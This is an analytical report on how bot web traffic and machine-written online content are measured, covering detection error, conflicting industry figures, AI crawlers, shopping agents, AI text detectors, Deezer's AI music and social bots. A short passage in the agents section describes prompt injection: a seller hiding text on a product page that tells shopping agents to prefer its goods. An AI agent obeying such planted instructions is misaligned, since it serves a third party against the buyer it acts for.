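A stock exchange knows which firm sent each order, but website owners usually know much less about their visitors. They, or security companies working for them, have to infer which requests come from bots, so every published figure for bot traffic depends on fallible detection methods.

### How websites detect bots

The simplest way to identify bots is to read the user-agent string, a label that browsers and bots normally send with each request. A browser's label might contain the name Chrome, while OpenAI's training-data crawler uses the name GPTBot. But anyone who writes a bot can choose its label. According to Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026), 41% of malicious bot traffic in 2025 was labelled as Chrome.

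Other bots use the names of well-known crawlers because many websites let those crawlers in. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) states that a "significant portion" of requests in the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from other sources, but gives no percentage. TechIntelPro's *DataDome report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* (2026) reports that DataDome, another security company, found the most impersonation for Perplexity's crawler, with nearly 2.4% of requests in its name being fake. Both findings may be right, since the two companies have different customers.

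A website can check the name a bot gives against the network address that sent the request. Google's crawler, Googlebot, uses known blocks of addresses, so a "Googlebot" that connects from elsewhere is probably fake. Addresses can also expose bots that pose as browsers, since few people browse from a data centre. Bot operators get around this by routing requests through devices in ordinary homes. Websites can also mistake people for bots when privacy services such as Apple's iCloud Private Relay hide their addresses.

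Security companies also look at behaviour, such as the timing and order of requests. A visitor who opens 300 product pages in a minute is unlikely to be a person. But Thales' analysts saw bots change their behaviour within hours of a new block. Many websites show suspicious visitors a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. AI can now solve many of these puzzles, and some services pay people to solve them for bots.

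Detection systems obstruct real visitors too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block rates" of 7% to 15% from systems misfiring on real traffic. Errors of that size could easily distort a count. Let *b* be the true share of requests from bots, *d* the fraction of those requests that the system detects, and *f* the fraction of people's requests that it wrongly attributes to bots:

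measured bot share = *bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*

If bots make half of all requests and a detection system flags all of those but also mislabels 10% of people's requests as bot traffic, the measured bot share is 55%. If the system mislabels no requests from people but misses a fifth of those from bots, the measured share is 40%.

Changes in detection can also look like changes in traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which analyses Cloudflare data, found that bots' share of all requests averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6% for the rest of the month. The jump came on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare began classifying more requests as automated, which seems more likely than bot operators around the world all increasing their traffic at once.

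### What the published figures count

Thales' figures come from websites and applications its customers protect. It divides the 53% for 2025 into 40% "bad bots", such as password-guessing programs and unwanted scrapers (bots that copy information from websites), and 13% "good bots", such as search crawlers. HUMAN Security analysed more than one quadrillion interactions with its customers' sites in 2025. Its chief executive, Stu Solomon, put the machine share at about 50%, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026).

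Cloudflare's sample is wider, since its network serves roughly a fifth of the web, according to The Dallas Express' *Bots Surpass Human Traffic Online, Cloudflare CEO Says* (2026). The much-quoted split of 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans, reported in Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026), covers requests for web pages. Bots make a much smaller share of the total when Cloudflare counts all requests, including those for images and other files.

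| Source | What it counts | Period | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Traffic to its customers' sites and applications | 2024 | 51% |
| Thales | Traffic to its customers' sites and applications | 2025 | 53% |
| HUMAN Security, via MediaPost | Traffic to its customers' sites | 2025 | About 50% |
| Cloudflare, via Tom's Hardware | Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | All web requests | June 2026 | 34.8% |

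All three companies sell protection against bots, so they have a reason to publicise large numbers. They also see only their own customers' traffic. CNBC's *AI and bots have officially taken over the internet, report finds* (2026) quotes Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics at Indiana University, who calls counts based on user-agent strings "very noisy estimates" that depend on the sample and on where the measurements come from.

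Thales' breakdown by industry supports him. Bots made up 27% of traffic to gambling sites and 73% of traffic to telecoms companies. Suppose a security company's traffic is split evenly between these two industries, so that bots make up half of it. If telecoms companies' share of the traffic then grows to 60%, the overall bot share rises to almost 55%, even though the bot share within each industry hasn't changed. That increase is more than twice the one Imperva reported between 2024 and 2025.

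The share of requests made by bots also varies by country. In June 2026 it was 76.6% for requests from Singapore and 11.8% for those from Mexico, according to TechnologyChecker, which notes that the highest shares are in places with many data centres. The worldwide share therefore partly reflects where companies rent servers.

Estimates for the past differ even more. CNBC reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, has said bots made up about 20% of internet traffic before generative AI. In Thales' series, their share fell from 46% in 2015 to 37% in 2019, then rose to 53% in 2025.

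In June 2026, Prince announced that bots had passed people for the first time in the internet's history. He had first expected this at the end of 2027, and later in early 2027. But Cloudflare's earlier data show that bots were already ahead at the start of 2025. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that bots other than Googlebot and AI bots made half of page requests at that time, seven percentage points more than people. People therefore made about 43% and bots of all kinds about 57%, almost exactly the bot share reported in June 2026.

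In early June 2025 the gap between people and these other bots widened to 25 percentage points, so people can't have made more than 37.5% of page requests. By December their share was back up to 47%. Cloudflare may have changed its methods since then, and AI agents may well explain much of the rise in 2026. But the June announcement describes at least the second time bots had been ahead on this measure.

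### How the choice of unit changes the result

Suppose bots make 57 of every 100 page requests and fetch only the page, while a person's browser also loads 70 images, scripts and other files with each page. People then make 43 × 71 = 3,053 requests and bots make 57, so the bots' share of all requests is 57 ÷ 3,110, or 1.8%.

Cloudflare's actual figure for all requests in June 2026 was 34.8%, so these assumptions are far too extreme. What matters is how many requests people make for each page they open, compared with bots. If *b* is the bots' share of page requests and *r* is that ratio, then:

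bots' share of all requests = *b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*)

In the example *r* is 71, but Cloudflare's two percentages imply that it was really about 2.5. Many bots load images and scripts too, and browsers reuse files they have already downloaded. Some bots and phone apps also exchange data with a website without opening a page, which adds to total requests but not to page requests.

The bots' share could be different again if measured in bytes. If a page's text takes up 50 kilobytes and its other files add two megabytes, the bots in the example would account for about 3% of the data. An hour of video at one gigabyte would contain as much data as 20,000 of the bots' page requests. These file sizes are assumptions, but they show how bots could make most page requests without accounting for most internet traffic.

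News reports often omit what was counted. The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents, bots surpass humans in traffic online, Cloudfare says* reported the figure as almost 60% of "all Internet traffic worldwide". FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared it with a figure of 30% from nine months earlier and followed the comparison with the question "Ninety percent next year?" But the 30% was a share of all requests, and on that measure bots' share had risen by about five percentage points, not the 27 that the comparison implied.

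A similar error made crawling for AI training look much bigger than it was. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026) put bots at 57.4% of page requests, "training crawlers alone" at 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers at 10.7%. The two crawler shares add up to 61.3%, more than the share for all bots. They are close to TechnologyChecker's June shares of *AI crawling*, which were 52.3% for training and 10.1% for search.

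Counting page requests also gives great weight to anyone who uses an AI agent. According to *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows* (Elkins, 2026), a person might look at five websites before buying something, while an AI service might look at 5,000. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 shoppers browse for themselves and one uses such a service, with one request per website. The 999 make 4,995 requests and the service makes 5,000. Bots then make just over half of the requests, even though 99.9% of the shoppers chose for themselves and the remaining one asked for help.

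Bots' share of web traffic can rise even while human traffic grows. HUMAN Security found that automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025 and human traffic by 3.1%. Its headline finding was that automated traffic grew "eight times faster", but if bots made up about half of all traffic at the end of that growth, their share had risen by roughly five percentage points, from about 45% a year earlier.

### Whose goals bots serve

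A search engine's crawler serves the company that runs the search engine. Googlebot made 4.5% of page requests in 2025, yet Belson reports that nearly 90% of the visitors search engines sent to Cloudflare's customers came from Google. Google strongly influences what people read, mainly by ranking pages after its crawler has fetched them. If Googlebot fetched every page twice as often, Google's results might be more up to date, but Google's power over them would hardly change.

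Training crawlers copy text in bulk for companies that develop AI models. At its peak in 2025, crawling for training was seven to eight times as common as crawling for AI search and 32 times as common as fetching pages to answer users' questions. A training crawler doesn't alter the website, but an owner who blocks it today can't remove last year's articles from a model already trained on them.

Some bots work for the website's owner. A monitoring service that checks once a minute whether a shop's home page is working makes 1,440 requests a day. If the page also gets 200 human visits a day, bots make 88% of the requests. The bots' requests affect only how soon the owner finds out that the site is down.

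Price-checking bots usually work for competitors, resellers or comparison sites, and they can interfere with the decisions of the business whose prices they check. Thales describes bots that constantly search for airline fares without booking. Airlines use the number of searches per booking as a sign of demand, so these searches can distort pricing and capacity planning. An airline program that raises a fare in response is reacting to demand that doesn't exist. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the airline's control loop fails at the sensing step. Other bots reserve seats or fill shopping carts without paying, which keeps real customers from buying.

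Criminals use bots to attack passwords. In one common kind of attack, a bot takes usernames and passwords stolen from one website and tries them on another, because many people reuse them. Thales found that financial services received 46% of attempts to take over accounts. If an attempt succeeds, the customer loses control of the account to a person who wants the money.

Some bots serve people more directly, by fetching pages for a chatbot's users. Belson reports that traffic from ChatGPT-User, which opens web pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, followed a weekly pattern and fell between June and August, when many students and workers were on holiday. This is fairly good evidence that people's requests drive the bot's activity. But one request can lead to many page visits. IBM researcher Sandi Besen says in the company's *The web's top user?* (2026) that a research agent might run about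 20 searches for a single question.

Thales labels bots "good" or "bad" by what they do to the website, so these labels don't show whether people control the bots. A ticket tout's bot, for example, is labelled bad even though it does what the tout wants.

### How owners keep bots out

A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may read the site and the parts they may read. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it, so Belson compares it to a "keep out" sign. Owners of the 10,000 most popular web domains banned AI crawlers such as GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot from the whole site more often than any others.

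Owners can ban Googlebot in this way at any time, but they rarely do, even though it collects pages for AI training as well as for search. A shop that disappeared from Google could lose most of its visitors from search engines, and it may not be able to afford that. Owners can use a separate entry in robots.txt to refuse to let Google train its Gemini models on their pages, but they depend on Google to honour it.

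Cloudflare sells a tool that records when crawlers break a site's robots.txt rules and lets the owner block them, so its customers presumably see such violations. Thales found that rules written by its customers blocked 11.9% of AI crawler traffic. The blocked crawlers may have included some that ignored a ban in robots.txt and some that visited sites without one, so this percentage doesn't measure how often crawlers disobey robots.txt.

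Blocking is more effective because the server refuses to send the page. In Cloudflare's data, the share of crawler requests that returned the type of error code used for refusals rose from 14% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37% a year later, while the share that succeeded fell from 73% to 47%. Some of these errors come from requests for pages that don't exist, although TechnologyChecker describes them all as blocks. Even so, the size of the increase suggests that many more site owners, or the security companies they hire, are blocking crawlers.

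A refused request still counts as a request. Suppose a shop gets 600 page requests a day from people and 400 from bots, and then starts refusing the bots. If the bots retry each refused request twice, they make 1,200 requests and their share rises from 40% to 67%. That increase could be mistaken for growing control, even though the owner now blocks every bot request.

Blocking works best against bots that identify themselves honestly, so strict rules may keep out crawlers that are open about their purpose and let through those that hide it. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide*, the company manually approves well-behaved services that follow its guidelines for its list of "verified" bots. These bots can prove who runs them through their network address or a cryptographic signature. A scraper that identifies itself as Chrome and uses a household's internet connection can't prove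 this, but it can avoid a block aimed at GPTBot.

Many owners also have little protection. TechnologyChecker found a bot-defence product on about 19% of the 29.9 million business domains it examined, most often Google's reCAPTCHA. Its crawler can detect only some products, so the true proportion is probably higher.

Attackers can use a login check to run up its owner's costs. A health insurer texted customers a one-time code whenever they registered or logged in. Bots requested huge numbers of these codes for accounts created with temporary or invalid email addresses, which cost the insurer about $300,000 over 20 days, Thales reports. The check worked as designed but had no spending limit, a weakness it shared with Knight Capital's trading router. The insurer then limited how often anyone could request a code and blocked registrations from temporary addresses.

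Charging bots is a newer option, between free access and a ban. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human* announces a waiting list for a service that lets owners charge for any web page, dataset or connection to their software, with payment in stablecoins (digital currencies designed to hold a fixed value). Owners can charge only bots that they can identify and block, since a scraper that can pass as a person has no reason to pay.

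Security companies gain power from this. If Cloudflare removed a crawler from its verified list, many websites might block it without their owners having considered that crawler. The removal would barely change traffic figures, but it could determine which AI companies can read much of the web.

### Costs without a loss of control

Bots can do a lot of harm without taking control from anyone. Each request uses computing power that the site's owner usually pays for, and some crawlers send requests so quickly that their traffic resembles an attack. Thales found that 4% of AI crawler sessions triggered rules against attempts to overwhelm a site with traffic. The insurer lost $300,000, but the attack compromised no customer data, and the company could still tighten its own rules afterwards.

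Publishers worry more about losing readers. Search engines have long copied their pages and sent visitors in return, but AI services send far fewer. According to Cloudflare, Google's bots requested 4.9 pages for every visit that came from Google's services in the third quarter of 2026. The figure was 309 for OpenAI, 988 for Anthropic and 1,083 for Perplexity.

These ratios change quickly. Anthropic's had been 5,143 in the previous quarter. They may also overstate the imbalance, because a visit counts only if the visitor's browser reports which service the visitor came from. But the gap between Google and the AI companies is so wide that missing reports probably don't explain all of it.

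A newspaper that loses half its readers to chatbots can still decide what to publish and which crawlers to admit, but it may not be able to pay its reporters. Blocking a chatbot's crawler won't bring readers back if the chatbot can get similar news elsewhere. Rynne Whitnah of IBM points out that advertising pays for much of the news online and that nobody has worked out how agents should pay for the content they use. The loss of income is serious because it could weaken the public's access to reliable news even while every editor remains free to publish. Bots' share of page requests measures this loss poorly, because a request from a monitoring bot counts the same as one from a chatbot that replaces a reader.

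### AI agents that fill in forms and buy

HUMAN Security found that traffic from AI agents, which do more than read, grew by 7,851% in a year, from almost nothing. In December 2025 agents produced 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, while training crawlers produced 74% and scrapers that supply AI services with fresh information produced 24%.

The report's 1.7% is agents' share of AI-driven traffic, so their share of all traffic must be smaller. If AI-driven traffic were a tenth of all traffic, for example, agents would account for 0.17% of the total. Solomon told MediaPost that about 2% of the online traffic his company observed was agentic. If he was rounding up the 1.7%, he treated a share of AI-driven traffic as a share of all the traffic his company observed.

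Agents still mostly browsed in 2025. Product and search pages received 77% of their traffic, account pages 8.8%, login pages 5% and checkout pages 2.3%. If the same proportions held in December, roughly one AI-driven request in 2,500 came from an agent at a checkout. A visit to a checkout page doesn't show whether the purchase went through, or whether the user had picked the product and approved the payment, though HUMAN Security takes the checkout figure as evidence that agents now make purchases "without direct human involvement".

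Agents are also a small part of the economy so far. The research firm PitchBook estimates that people could plausibly hand roughly $20 trillion of work to agents and that about 1% of it now goes through them, according to Osmonbekov. PitchBook's analyst Rudy Yang says agents can't yet take full part in online commerce because nobody has settled how they should pay or who is liable for their mistakes.

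Still, a shopping agent comes much closer to making decisions than a crawler does. Suppose someone asks an agent for running shoes in their size for under $100. The agent opens 400 product pages and orders one pair. The person sets the goal and the limit, while the agent chooses the brand, the seller and the exact price. That matters little for shoes, which the buyer can send back. If the person let an agent choose a health insurance policy, they might not discover a bad choice until they needed treatment, when it would be too late to switch.

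The agent may also respond to someone else's goals. Thales lists prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text a model will read, among the risks of language models. A seller could hide a sentence on a product page telling agents to prefer its shoes, and an agent that obeyed would no longer meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition for the buyer. The seller would have influenced the purchase through a single page request.

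Shops have trouble telling helpful agents from fraudulent ones, because both may browse quickly and go straight to the checkout. PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* (2026) supports this with HUMAN Security's finding that the rates of benign and malicious automation differ by only half a percentage point. But that finding shows that the two are about equally common, which doesn't mean they look alike. HUMAN Security must have been able to tell them apart, at least roughly, to count them separately.

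A shop can refuse all agents if it can detect them, but its customers may then buy from a competitor that allows agents. Blocking them loses a shop very few sales while agents make up such a small share of visits, but it will lose more as more people shop through agents.

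## Machine-made content: how much is produced and how much is read

Researchers have even less evidence for identifying machine-written text than for identifying bot traffic. An article has no network address to check, and few publishers say whether they used AI, so researchers estimate the machine-written share of the web from the writing itself, using software called a detector.

### How researchers estimate the share

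To estimate how much of the web is machine-written, researchers start with a sample of pages, often from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages. They run a detector that scores the text of each page, and count pages that score above a set threshold as machine-written. They can then correct the resulting share for the detector's errors, although many published figures don't include this correction.

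Some detectors are models trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose likelier words than people do. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used a detector of the second kind to look for websites that consist mainly of machine-written text. One of the sites it wrongly flagged hosts the Bible, which is so common in training data that language models predict it easily.

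The correction rearranges the formula for the measured share of bot traffic. Here the detection rate is the fraction of machine-written articles that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the fraction of human-written ones that it flags by mistake:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

According to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the detector the agency used in 2025 had a false positive rate of 4.2%. If it flags 50% of a set of articles and detects 99% of the AI-generated ones, the true share of AI-generated articles is (50 − 4.2) ÷ (99 − 4.2), or about 48%.

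The correction matters much more when machine text is rare. If the same detector flagged 5% of a newspaper's articles, the true share would be 0.8%, and about five out of six flagged articles would be false alarms. A low detection rate, by contrast, lowers the observed share. If the detector caught only 73% of machine-written articles, an observed share of 50% would mean a true share of about 67%.

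Both error rates depend on the kind of page. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set their main detector to flag 1% of the human writing in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text. It flagged 4.5% of the pages in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. Anyone who assumed a 1% error rate would have wrongly concluded that AI wrote more than a quarter of the bilingual pages. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have triggered them.

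Detection rates also fall as language models improve. In September 2026, He and Govindan made 67 test sites with an AI tool from the website builder Wix. Their system caught none of them, though it had caught nearly all the sites they made with Wix's tool in 2025. A commercial detector from Pangram caught all 67, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector. Large studies that use free detectors and don't correct for missed text are therefore likely to underestimate the machine-written share, and by more each year.

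### Why mixed writing strains the method

The formula assumes that each article was written either by a person or by a machine. But a writer may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, as Axios points out. If a journalist writes 800 words and asks a chatbot to tighten them, it isn't clear which category the article belongs in.

Visokay and colleagues tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts co-written by people and language models. The models had typically produced about three quarters of the text. One detector flagged 94% of these texts and the other flagged 34%. Both had detected about 72% of the fully machine-written English text in another test, so those results did not predict this disagreement.

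Researchers differ in how they count text that combines human and AI writing. Graphite generally counts an article if AI wrote or helped to write most of it. Visokay and colleagues count pages with AI-edited text as well as AI-generated text. He and Govindan want to count only sites where people contributed little. When they had language models polish the human writing on 328 sites, their system still classified almost all of those sites as human. A company that wrote its own web pages and had a chatbot polish them would probably raise Visokay and colleagues' estimate but not He and Govindan's.

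Graphite did not test how well its detectors handle AI drafts that people have edited. One of them, GPTZero, labelled 6.4% of the articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Mixed articles may be that rare, or the detectors may be labelling many of them as either human-written or AI-generated.

### How much machine-written text is online

For its 2026 study, Graphite drew 55,400 English-language articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 from Common Crawl. It ran three commercial detectors on each article and averaged the results. AI wrote most of the text in 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and in 48% after two years. The share has stayed close to half since early 2025.

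Graphite measured false positives on the 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT and found rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. To measure how often the detectors missed AI-written text, it had three recent models write 2,000 articles each. The detectors missed fewer than 2% of these on average. Correcting for both error rates lowers the latest estimate from 49.9% to about 49.6%.

The 2025 study, which this one replaces, used a single, less accurate detector. That difference would explain roughly half to three quarters of the 3.3-point gap between the two studies' estimates. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported the older study's most striking result, that AI articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024, but the newer study puts the AI share at 48% then.

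Graphite's sample doesn't cover the whole internet, only pages that have a publication date and code that marks them as articles for search engines. Sites that depend on search traffic have more reason to add that code, and they may also be more likely to publish machine-written text.

Academic and non-profit researchers have used broader or different samples. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses random English-language pages from Common Crawl. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of newly published websites from the Internet Archive. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,000 online articles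 from about 1,500 newspapers.

| Source | What it counts as machine-made | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-written or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| He and Govindan | New English websites, almost entirely AI-written | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, with signs of AI | July 2026 | 35% |
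| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, with signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, AI-written or AI-edited | August 2026 | About 24% |
| Russell and colleagues | New newspaper articles, wholly or partly AI-written | Summer 2025 | 9.1% |

Much of the variation comes from the age of the pages. The two figures from Bestvater and colleagues come from the same detector and crawl, but the lower one includes pages that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, while the higher one covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Dated pages make up 10% to 15% of each sample and are not a random selection, according to Pew Research Center's notes on method.

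Other differences are harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, more than three times the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier. Both teams used Common Crawl and the same free Pangram detector. Correcting the 10% for a 1% false positive rate and a 73% detection rate would raise it only to about 12.5%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices, such as the threshold, which part of each page they analysed, and Visokay and colleagues' decision to exclude very short pages. Both studies find a steep rise, so the rise is better established than either estimate of the level.

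Visokay and colleagues also find that the rise is speeding up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since then, whereas Graphite finds a plateau. But Visokay and colleagues measure AI's share of all pages, and Graphite its share of new articles. Suppose a web starts with 100 human-written pages, 20 pages are replaced at random each year, and AI writes half of the replacements. AI's share of all pages rises to 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three, though its share of new pages stays constant. Each rise is smaller than the last, so a plateau in new pages can't by itself produce an acceleration. AI writing may still be spreading quickly on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as those of shops and small businesses, or through edits to older pages.

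Government websites are the closest these studies come to official documents. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of pages on .gov domains contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 29.5% on .com domains. Bestvater and colleagues put the .gov share at 0.8% in 2026, but they had only 669 .gov pages, so that figure is based on about five pages. Neither result is much evidence of how officials draft laws, decisions or letters.

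Russell and colleagues found AI writing in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and in 9.3% of those at smaller ones. Pangram staff helped write the study, which used Pangram's AI detector. But an independent test cited in the study found that the detector had a false positive rate of 0.08%, so false positives are unlikely to explain either figure.

### Two figures that people often misread

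The best-known forecast is that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. Europol, the EU's police agency, published it in *Facing Reality?* (2022), which attributed the forecast to "experts" and said that as much as 90% of content "may be" synthetic. Axios presented it in 2025 as Europol's own estimate. The report's definition of synthetic media included anything that AI had generated or manipulated, such as retouched images and video. The forecast was far too high for text, and nobody has a comparable count of all the images and video online.

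For *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Brian Thompson and colleagues collected 6.4 billion sentences that appeared online in at least two languages. About 57% of them belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages, and the poor quality of these sets suggested that machines had translated many of them. People cite the study as evidence that AI had generated 57% of the web by 2024, but the sample left out all text that existed in only one language. Dolezal and colleagues list the study among those that cover a restricted part of the internet.

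Translation also differs from writing. A hotel that uses software to publish its breakfast hours in 12 languages adds 12 sentences to such a sample, but an employee chose the content of all 12.

### From writing to reading

Kulveit and colleagues asked about widely consumed content because an article that nobody opens can't influence anyone. Links between websites roughly indicate where readers are likely to go. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by PageRank, a score that estimates how often someone following links at random would arrive at each one. AI-written or AI-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-scoring group, which includes Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-scoring group, which includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

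Weighting each group's pages by its PageRank would lower the overall AI share from 24% to between 15% and 21%. Real readers don't follow links at random, though, and many arrive through search engines.

In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms. AI had written 14% of the articles and people the other 86%. Graphite contrasts this with the roughly equal numbers of new articles by people and AI, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of ranking because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT. In the data from Bestvater and colleagues, including older and undated pages reduces the AI share from 35% to 10%. A search engine that ignored authorship could therefore show a much smaller share of AI articles than the share among new articles.

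The order of the results is better evidence. Only 7% of the articles in first place were AI-written. When Graphite randomly picked one human-written and one AI-written page for the same search term, the human-written page tended to rank higher. Correcting for false positives would lower the 14% to about 10% and the 7% to about 3%, if the detector's error rates are the same for articles that rank well. Age may explain some of the remaining difference, because older pages have had longer to attract links.

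Bing seems to rank machine-written and human-written text more equally than Google does. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to guides and looked at the top 20 results for each. They classified 13.6% of the sites they could analyse as almost entirely machine-written. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the others, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 44% of the queries. Google may be better at keeping machine-written text out of its top results, or how-to queries may attract more of it.

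AI-written articles are also a minority of what chatbots cite when they search the web. Graphite found in 2025 that AI had written 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested four services with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that AI had written about 16% of their sources. The two studies used different questions, so the lower figure isn't good evidence of a decline.

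These percentages leave out the chatbot's answer, which is machine-written whatever its sources are. Bestvater and colleagues report that around half of American adults use chatbots and 24% use them daily. Someone who reads one chatbot answer instead of five human-written articles has switched entirely to machine-written text, but no count of web pages would record the change. Machine-written text could therefore make up more of what people read than its share of search results suggests.

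### Uploads and listeners on Deezer

The music service Deezer can compare production with attention because it sees both uploads and plays. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*, reported in July that AI-generated tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the company's own Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. These tracks made up more than 50% of deliveries on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams.

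Most of those streams may not have come from listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the number of plays, usually to collect royalties. If AI tracks receive 2% of all streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.3% of all streams. In the fraudulent cases, a person chose to upload the track to make money, and what it sounded like hardly mattered.

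The share of streams is low partly because Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and its staff's playlists, so listeners mostly have to look for them. The figures show that a platform can keep a large volume of uploads from reaching many listeners, but we can't infer from them how much AI music people would hear on a service that recommended it freely.

In a later Deezer announcement, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey of music streaming users in eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The two groups are different people, but a gap this wide suggests that many listeners don't recognise AI music when they hear it.

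Still, one track is a very low threshold. If every library held 500 tracks and each track had a 0.17% chance of being AI-generated, 57% of libraries would contain at least one. AI music may therefore have reached most listeners while taking up very little of their listening time.

Listeners who can't recognise AI music can't avoid it without help. Deezer plans to let them remove fully AI-generated music from search results before the end of 2026. Listeners could then make a choice that the company has so far made for them, although they would still depend on Deezer's detector. Deezer also licenses that detector to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to the problem.

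### Automated accounts and their influence

On social media, how much an account posts is a poor guide to how many people it reaches. Sandra González-Bailón and Manlio De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, studied millions of posts on Twitter during political unrest in two countries. Accounts that Twitter had verified, such as those of news organisations and public figures, were much more visible than bots, but bots attracted more attention than ordinary human accounts.

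That study predates ChatGPT, so its bots could not write the way current models do. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They analysed about nine million comments and two million longer posts, and flagged only those their detector rated as very likely to be machine-written. Such text was a marginal part of the whole. Its highest monthly share of comments was 8.5%, in a community for teenagers, and it never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics community. A small fraction of users often produced much of it.

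La Cava and colleagues compared comments by upvotes minus downvotes and found that machine-written ones did about as well as human ones, and in a few cases better. So there is no obvious reason to expect readers to ignore machine text if it became ten times as common. The study left out comments too short for reliable detection and ended before the most capable current models appeared, so the true share today could be much higher.

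An account that posts machine-written text isn't necessarily automated. A teenager who pastes in a chatbot's reply has chosen to post it, and may have asked for that opinion. Someone who runs a thousand automated accounts has also chosen the message, but readers see what looks like a thousand people agreeing. This apparent agreement gives the operator far more influence than other users have, without giving any to the software.

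Experiments on persuasion give better evidence of changed minds than upvotes, which don't prove that a comment persuaded anyone. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where one side was clearly more persuasive than the other. The researchers had assigned each side its position, so GPT-4 chose only its arguments.

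### Who chooses the message

People usually decide to have a machine write an article, but they may decide little of its content. He and Govindan found 18 websites whose advertising income went into the same account. Each covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, under the name of an invented author, and together they had published more than 290,000 posts. The owner presumably wanted advertising revenue and may never have read most of the posts, and a model probably determined nearly all of their content.

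Russell and colleagues checked newspaper articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and found hallucinated claims, meaning statements that a model had made up, in 41% of them. Such claims were 8.2 times as common in these articles as in those labelled human-written. A newspaper that lets a model supply facts and doesn't check them has given up more control over its message than one that uses a model to correct grammar, even if the detector flags both. Readers can seldom tell which has happened, since only seven of a sample of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI.

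Prominent people also draft with AI under their own names. Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in 4.5% of opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and in 0.7% of the papers' news articles from the same period. The flagged pieces included some by US senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. A senator's opinion piece can reach far more people than an obscure web post, so AI use in a small share of these newspapers' articles may matter more than AI use in a large share of web pages.

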